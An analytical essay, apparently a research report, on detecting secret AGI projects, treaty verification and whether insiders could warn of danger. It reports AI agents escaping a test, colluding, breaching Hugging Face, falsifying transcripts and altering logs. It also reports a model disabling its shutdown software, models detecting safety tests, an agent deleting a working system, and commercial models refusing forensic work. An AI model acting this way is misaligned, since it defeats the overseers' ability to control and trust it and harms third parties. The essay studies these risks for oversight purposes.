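Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold of 10 megawatts is based on one image-recognition program, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But these figures apply only to sites that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

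A secret AGI project is unlikely to be on the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) point out that large training runs need constant repairs. One Meta run, on land, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. They think a government would be more likely to build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

Hiding a project of a given size is getting easier. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If that continues for five years, the same amount of computing will need

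130 ÷ 1.6⁵ ≈ 12 megawatts

which is close to the size at which satellites start to miss sites. But the most advanced projects are growing faster than chips are improving. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. A secret project that wanted to lead the world would therefore become easier to see, while one that repeated what others had done a few years earlier would become harder.

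Even a perfect satellite image would show only that a project existed, because a data center's cooling towers look the same whether or not the model being trained there is safe. If the cooling fans stopped, the developers might have halted training after a frightening result, or they might be replacing the chips.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a closed test at OpenAI. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could attack computer systems and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models.

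Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. The company's staff had used more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruder did and which data it reached, but they did not know which model the system used or who was running it.

OpenAI did not know either. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July the two companies compared their findings. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

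The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI on its own, because its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. But Hugging Face could not have learned from that name that the attack came from a test, or that nobody had ordered it.

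OpenAI's technical report, published later, describes events inside the company that had left no trace outsiders could recognise. The warning signs went back to May, when an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June security staff traced unusual activity to the same kind of test and decided there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut that system down and fixed some of its weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped how much the agents were communicating.

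OpenAI also invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI at first said the agents broke in to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Even the developer's first explanation was therefore probably wrong.

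METR's access was limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier warning signs. The researchers had to use AI to read most of the material, and agents had falsified small passages in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. Even an inspector with full access to a project's records could therefore be reading passages that a model had falsified.

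If the same accident had happened in a secret government project, the victim would still have published a statement, provided it was a foreign company like Hugging Face and not a state-owned one. But the government could then have denied everything, and nobody outside the project could have counted the agents or read their messages.

### What openness adds

Outsiders can follow what a project can do by reading its scientific papers, and they can also learn something when the papers suddenly stop. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He was right, but he couldn't tell from the missing papers how the work was going.

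Anyone can test a model that its developer has released for download, and outsiders can also use such models in their own investigations. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, so it used a downloadable Chinese model on its own computers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the models that refused were Anthropic's.

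Customers find faults that developers miss. In December 2025, an AI agent at Amazon's cloud business, assigned a routine repair, deleted and rebuilt a working system, causing a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues rate conversations that users publish as one of the most practical sources of evidence about models that deceive people or ignore instructions. One monitoring project has collected hundreds of incidents from such conversations.

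A state can remove all three sources by banning publication, keeping its models to itself and serving no outside customers. Bollinger and colleagues found that many of the most revealing records, such as a developer's internal logs, are private anyway. They also found that outsiders see less as models move from shared cloud services to an organisation's own machines.

Public products are also a poor guide to models that a developer uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack the systems around it during the same kind of exercise. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it means that millions of customers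 could use a product without seeing how a similar model behaves in the laboratory.

### Checking how states use their chips

Several groups have proposed treaties that would limit the most powerful AI, with inspections to enforce them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what a country does with its chips. Three use hardware: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage.

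The hardware methods need more research before they could withstand a government determined to cheat. One that is making progress relies on measuring electricity use. During training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and their power use rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes that a meter outside the operator's control can detect this rhythm, and that disguising it is expensive. But someone has to get permission to install the meter, and it can show only that training is going on, not what the model has learned.

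Whistleblower programmes could start sooner because they need no new technology, though Baker and colleagues admit that their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues more optimistically that some insiders would probably come forward, because states would sign such a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI. This is plausible for a country with open debate, but an authoritarian government could sign for diplomatic reasons and staff a secret project with people who are not worried.

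A project could also split its training among many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests looking for the purchases, as investigators do with money laundering, since finding even one site could expose the others. Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail. They compared eight proposals and found that these focused more on monitoring chips that inspectors already know about. Tracking new chips from the factory would help, because few companies can make the most advanced ones. But Horinger already runs on Huawei's chips, and tracking would help less against a government with its own chip industry unless inspectors could enter those factories too.

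Even perfect verification would show only that a state was following the treaty's technical rules. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone must separately work out whether those rules make AI safe. If a treaty limited only the amount of computing, a project could obey it and still produce a model that deceived its developers. A treaty that also let inspectors test the model would be more likely to reveal dangerous abilities.

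### A duty to report accidents

Other proposals would require developers to report accidents, as nuclear plants do. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies quickly notify a government agency of incidents. It cites American nuclear rules, which require plants to report an incident within one to 24 hours of discovering it, depending on its severity. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also describes reporting procedures as crucial.

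A 24-hour reporting rule that covered only attacks on other companies would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced it the next day. A rule that also covered serious failures inside a developer's network could have required a report by 6 July, five days before the break-in. Officials would then have had time to ask whether testing should resume, though they might have judged OpenAI's repairs sufficient, as OpenAI did.

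In an authoritarian state, the agency that received a report of an accident could belong to the project's sponsor. Foreigners would learn of the accident only if a treaty required the sponsor to report it to them, as the 1986 nuclear convention does for releases that may cross a border. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), which cites that convention and the International Health Regulations, considers what should trigger an international response. The trigger is harder to define for AI than for radiation. A dangerous test result may matter to every country even if nothing has crossed a border, and a government could keep it secret by insisting nothing had happened.

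### Why fallout is a poor comparison

The Soviet government could not keep the fallout from Chernobyl inside its borders, but an AGI project can disconnect its computers from the internet, and it has security reasons to do so. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends strict internal barriers and one-way data links to protect models from hostile states. If they worked, these defences could also stop a misbehaving model from reaching a foreign company that might notice it.

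Outsiders can identify fallout or a virus. Swedish scientists identified Chernobyl's fallout in 1986, and a laboratory in Bangkok identified the new coronavirus in 2020 once it had a published sequence for comparison. Hugging Face had thousands of records of what an AI intruder had done but could not tell which model it was. A secret model would be even harder to identify, because outsiders would have no known example of its behaviour to compare it with.

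Unlike radioactive iodine, an AI system can also try to avoid detection. Some of OpenAI's agents looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done. A more capable model might hide its misconduct from its developers as well as from foreigners. In that case, people outside the project might not see any sign of the misconduct until it caused harm.

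## What would happen to a warning from inside an authoritarian AGI project?

If a model's misconduct left no trace abroad, foreigners could learn of it only from someone on the project. China is the best-documented example of an authoritarian sponsor that person could face, because it has leading AI developers and a long record of punishing disclosures. Other authoritarian governments could become sponsors by buying enough chips, and an elected government could turn authoritarian after a project had begun.

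Nobody has shown publicly that China runs a secret AGI project. Its best-known models come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, though state-funded institutes also want to build AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two groups that use Wuhan as a test bed, but the groups' leaders have presented the work at public forums. A warning from a secret project is therefore hypothetical, but there is evidence about the conditions Chinese AI staff already work under.

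### How free are Chinese AI staff to speak?

Some insiders at Chinese AI companies cannot travel abroad without permission. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May, citing anonymous sources, that government agencies had begun to require approval for people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Business Today (2026), officials choose whom to restrict by their importance to national technology priorities as well as by job title. In September Newtalk summarised a further Bloomberg report that some executives' spouses and children now needed approval too, even for short trips. The family requirement was not a complete travel ban, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many families it covers.

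Border rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 let Chinese ministries stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger "technological security" (Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). The rules set no limit on the length of this ban, although bans for other offences in the same article of the regulation last from six months to three years. The authorities need not tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security. China's internet regulator assured ordinary travellers that they had nothing to fear, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Two lawyers, Song and Guan, point out in *841 号令深度解读* (2026) that the rules create no general duty to get approval before travelling. The approvals that AI staff need therefore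 probably rest on separate, unpublished government instructions.

The authorities were restricting people in the industry before these rules existed. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that studies export controls, cites reports that in March the authorities barred the chief executive of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta was trying to buy, from leaving China. The authorities blocked the purchase the following month. Rules on foreign investment that took effect in July also limit how companies send technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

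The government appears to want to keep technology from the United States, not to silence people who warn of danger. But a researcher who cannot leave the country cannot defect as Vladimir Pasechnik did from the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989.

A researcher at a state project would also have to protect state secrets and the vaguer "work secrets". The immunity that China introduced in 2025 would not protect a researcher who warned of dangerous AI, because it covers reports of disease and poisoning. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within an hour, and most other operators within four. But the rules cover only incidents that harm networks, data or services. If a model deceived its testers on a closed network, that would probably not qualify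 until the model had caused such harm.

Chinese officials do discuss the danger. In 2024 a national standards committee warned in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* that AI might one day seek power and try to take control from humans. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*, describe it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. When they wrote, it did not test models itself, though several of its members did. Its experts include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, the only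 Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. A worried researcher might reach China's leaders through them, but the association has no evident power to enter a laboratory and investigate.

Chinese AI companies publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of those models had published results by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests privately.

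There are signs of change. In October 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced a safety department in its AI research unit, Seed. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) repeats a Chinese newspaper's claim that no other leading Chinese AI laboratory had one. The department planned to hire ten researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Later that month a Beijing group called Fangcun published test results critical of a new DeepSeek model. Chinese researchers can therefore criticise a Chinese model in public, at least once customers are using it. Fangcun had no special access, so it could not have tested a model that its developer kept secret.

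### A disclosure from Huawei

The best-known disclosure by a Chinese AI employee is about copying rather than danger. On 4 July 2025, a group called HonestAGI published an analysis suggesting that one of Huawei's Pangu models was derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei's laboratory denied this the next day, saying it had developed the model independently (The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025)).

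Almost immediately, someone who claimed to work on Pangu posted a long statement on the code-sharing site GitHub. Forums reposted it under the title *盘古之殇* ("The Sorrow of Pangu"). The writer alleged that another team had taken models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, trained them further and presented them as Huawei's own. According to the statement, colleagues had wanted to report this to an internal compliance office, but managers stopped them. It also claimed that more senior managers knew and did nothing because the good results helped them too.

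Nobody has publicly verified who wrote the statement, and the writer admitted that some of it came from colleagues. It is also unclear whether the writer still worked at the company. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) refers to a former employee, while the statement describes someone still there and about to resign. The statement is better evidence of what such a person fears than of the events it describes. The writer did not dare to quote internal records in case the company's information security staff traced them, and promised to post every day as proof of being safe. One forum reader worried that the writer would become "a second 251", referring to a former Huawei employee whom police had held for 251 days after a dispute over severance pay.

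Chinese readers can learn much more about the complaints of American insiders than about those of Chinese ones. On 4 October 2026 the state news agency Xinhua reported at length on David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI after more than three years. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model releases and called for AI companies to adopt layers of protection like those in aviation and nuclear power. Soviet newspapers could also freely report accidents in capitalist countries. The article may still help Chinese researchers, who can now cite state media when arguing for the same precautions.

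### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose a researcher on a secret state project finds that a new model obeys a safety rule in 998 of 1,000 standard tests. When the researcher removes details that might reveal that it is being tested, the model breaks the rule in 60 of 1,000 tests and writes false accounts of what it did.

The numbers are invented, but the behaviour is plausible. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two leading Chinese models could tell when researchers were evaluating them. Fangcun's DeepSeek model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested too. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning of imminent shutdown. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure was only 2%, so a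 small change in wording can decide whether a model looks safe.

The researcher's result would also have innocent explanations. The altered tests might have confused the model, for example. The physicists who found the control-rod fault at Ignalina in 1983 were in a similar position. They had measured a small effect in a few tests, and the conditions that made it disastrous had not yet occurred.

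### Up the hierarchy

The researcher first tells a supervisor. The closest precedent is again the Chernobyl control rod fault, which the designers played down and did not correct. It suggests that the most likely result is a milder report rather than an arrest. For example, a project director who had promised the leaders a model by a certain date could truthfully write that it had passed 99.8% of standard tests.

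Each further level adds a chance that the warning will stop. Suppose there are four managers between the researcher and the national leaders, and each passes on 70% of such warnings:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

If each manager independently passed on 70% of the warnings they received, fewer than a quarter would get past four managers. Real managers do not decide independently. A manager may find it easier to sign a report that a colleague has already signed, but managers may also share the same reason to stop it.

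An AI researcher would have one advantage over the reactor physicists, who could not have safely shown the Politburo a reactor explosion. The researcher could rerun the tests in front of an official the same day, but the demonstration might fail if the model detected that it was being tested again.

Even leaders who believed the warning might keep it secret, as Beijing did on 14 January 2020 when it privately told the provinces to prepare for a pandemic. Secret action could be enough if the AI project stopped using the model, but it would not help other laboratories whose models had the same fault. After the Leningrad accident in 1975, the ministry that ran the plant kept the findings from Chernobyl's staff. An AI project that feared its rivals would have a similar reason to keep quiet.

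### Sideways to colleagues

If the supervisor does nothing, the researcher might tell colleagues, as Ai Fen and Li Wenliang did in Wuhan. Those two doctors were able to send a photograph of a laboratory report to dozens of others, some of whom were treating similar patients at other hospitals. On a secret project, the people who could check the result would work in the same building and on the same monitored network, and security staff might also have banned phones. The warning would probably not spread as far as the one in Wuhan did, and the penalty could be much worse than Li's written reprimand, because the results would be a state secret from the start.

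Unlike Li's classmates, colleagues could still refuse to approve the model, and if enough of them did, the project might have to stop. The state's need for their skills might also protect them, as it seems to have protected Igor Kurchatov. In the Huawei writer's account, however, many employees knew about the alleged copying, and the team's most capable members left instead of organising a protest.

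American employees have found it easier to act together. In 2024, current and former OpenAI staff publicly asked for more openness and better protection for whistleblowers, as the OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* records. In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic voiced fears about unreleased models, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

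### Out to a foreign contact

The researcher's last option is to write to a foreign scientist or journalist. When Jiang Yanyong's statement about SARS reached *Time*, its reporter Susan Jakes could check it with staff at other military hospitals. But a foreign contact could not test the secret model, and test records sent by the researcher would not prove the warning true, because anyone can fabricate them.

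A second source would make a warning much more convincing. Suppose the contact initially thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the project has a deceptive model, and that a warning is five times as likely to arrive if the danger is real as if it is not. One warning would raise the probability to about 56% (5 to 4), and a second, independent warning of the same quality would raise it to about 86% (25 to 4). But the second warning has to come from someone who did not rely on the first source, and a small project may have no such person.

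The contact's government might believe the warning and still tell nobody, as the CIA did with its reports of the Kyshtym explosion. It might also hurry its own AGI work, which the researcher didn't intend, because it has learned that its rival has a model capable enough to deceive its testers.

Jiang could at least argue that patients' lives depended on the figures. Prosecutors could more easily call the AI researcher a traitor, because China and the United States regard AI as central to their military and economic rivalry. Chinese law allows a life sentence for supplying state secrets to foreigners, or death in the gravest cases. No known case shows how a court would treat a warning about AI, but people who revealed much less have been treated harshly, which suggests that the researcher would be too.

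### Fewer people who could refuse

A secret project may not employ many people who understand its models. If each of them has a 1% chance of disclosing a serious danger, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| People who know of the danger | Chance of at least one disclosure |
|---|---|
| 500 | 99% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 10 | 10% |

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and people's decisions influence one another. But a sponsor who cut the number of insiders would usually reduce the risk of disclosure without frightening anyone more.

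In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. During the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, a KGB special unit declined to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, and developers made them loyal to one leader, that leader would no longer need anyone's consent. The danger would be greater if the loyalty were secret, or if a small group had sole access to the most capable models.

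Their argument concerns coups, but it also applies to warnings. If a project replaces a tester with an AI system, that tester can no longer write to a journalist or refuse to sign a report. The remaining staff would also have less bargaining power, because the project could continue without them.

An AI system might refuse or report wrongdoing itself. In 2025, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the authorities or journalists in tests that gave it evidence of serious fraud and encouraged it to act boldly. But a sponsor could train its models not to do this, and it would have little reason to trust a warning from a model that had already deceived its testers.

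A project can also use AI to monitor the people who remain. The KGB assigned 27 people to a single American reporter in June 1986, but a project could have a model read every message its staff sent and flag anyone who copied unusual files, with hardly any extra employees. The Peking University institute in Wuhan is developing a broader system, a "social simulator" that combines data about individuals and public services. According to Hannas and colleagues, the institute's chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, has said the simulator could monitor population flows and provide "early warning", but they do not report that anyone uses it to find leakers. Automated surveillance would make mistakes, but a project might accept many false accusations to prevent one disclosure.

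### Why the leaders might listen

A dictator has a personal reason to fear a model that deceives its testers, because it might deceive him as well. Soviet leaders could order more RBMK reactors without putting their own rule at risk, but a ruler who used an uncontrollable model to run his army or police might lose control of them. The same risk limits how many people he can safely replace with AI, since someone has to check whether the systems are obeying. His fear of losing control is the best reason to expect a warning to fare better than it did at Chernobyl, but it helps only if the warning reaches him and he believes it.

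Leading Chinese scientists have better access to the leadership than the Wuhan doctors did. Singer and colleagues describe academics as important conduits for policy ideas in China. They also report that Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, soon after his company became famous in January 2025. A founder with such access could deliver a warning in person, though he would be describing a fault in his own product. Valery Legasov could also speak to the Politburo, but his recorded remarks there about the reactor's known weakness date from July 1986, after the explosion.

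The leaders can also send someone independent, as they sent Zhong Nanshan to Wuhan. But Zhong learned the truth from former students there, and an AI expert sent to a secret project would need equally frank contacts among its staff.

These considerations suggest that an internal warning about AI could do better than the warnings about the RBMK, though that depends heavily on one ruler's willingness to hear bad news. A public disclosure would probably do worse than Jiang's. This second judgement is firmer, because secrecy, surveillance and a small staff would all make disclosure harder whatever the ruler thought.

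### Would a secret project in a democracy be different?

American AI researchers can usually resign and say why. One resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company and its competitors of acting irresponsibly (Georgia Asian Times' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026)). Laws now protect some researchers who would rather warn the authorities and keep their jobs. These include California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act, which extends the EU's general whistleblower law to breaches of the act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025.

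| | California's SB 53 | Article 87 of the EU AI Act | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI |
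| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate | Employer or authorities, and the public in limited circumstances | Employer, federal authorities or Congress |

These laws would only partly cover the researcher with the deceptive model. SB 53 requires companies to report a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, but not if the deception occurs in a test meant to provoke it, so the company might have no duty to report the result. The researcher could still go to the attorney general, but would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

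In the EU, deceptive behaviour by a model is not in itself a breach, but a company's failure to assess and reduce the risk might be. The EU also protects some people who go public, for example when the authorities have not acted in time or the danger is imminent. Neither American measure protects someone who goes to a newspaper.

If a democratic government took over the project and classified it, much of this protection would disappear. SB 53 does not count risks from the federal government's lawful activities as catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act excludes AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes. American staff with security clearances could take a complaint to an inspector general or, through set procedures, to the intelligence committees of Congress, but they could go to prison for giving the same information to a reporter. The president can also remove inspectors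 general, as Donald Trump did with about 17 in January 2025.

A classified American project would therefore be more like Windscale than like today's AI companies. Its insiders would still have an advantage over their Chinese counterparts, because the congressional committees include members of the opposition, who do not owe their seats to the president. But those members may lack the time or expertise to judge a technical warning, and they too would have to keep the details secret.

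### What could help an insider?

Scientists could share methods for detecting deception without revealing anything about a secret model. The researcher might publish an experiment showing that a publicly available model behaves differently when the signs of a test are removed. Any laboratory could then repeat the experiment on its own models. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, Andrew Yao and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among the scientists who signed a statement warning that some AI systems were already showing signs of undermining their developers' control. Travel limits make such meetings harder, though papers can still cross borders. But future models may train on the published tests and learn to recognise them.

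Protected contacts abroad would help with warnings about a particular project. A group of scientists could receive reports, conceal their sources and look for corroboration, as ProMED does for disease. It could also pass a concern back to China through someone like Yao without revealing that it came from an insider. In January 2020, the case in Thailand influenced Beijing more than Zhang Yongzhen's warning from Shanghai had. But foreigners could not protect a researcher who remained in China, and if an intelligence agency ran the group, prosecutors could treat every message to it as spying. Independent scientists would be safer contacts, though a suspicious government might not distinguish them from an intelligence agency.

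An authoritarian sponsor is more likely to accept safety staff who report directly to its leaders, because such staff would strengthen its control. Their warnings would bypass the managers in the earlier calculation, and they could run their own tests instead of relying on the developers' summaries. To be more independent than the Soviet nuclear regulators were, they would need a separate budget and careers that did not depend on the project's director.

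Direct access to the leadership would not be enough. Andropov sent his 1979 memo about Chernobyl straight to the Central Committee, but he did not ask for any action. Safety staff would also need the authority to stop a training run until someone had answered their questions. A ruler in a hurry would find that authority much harder to grant than direct access.
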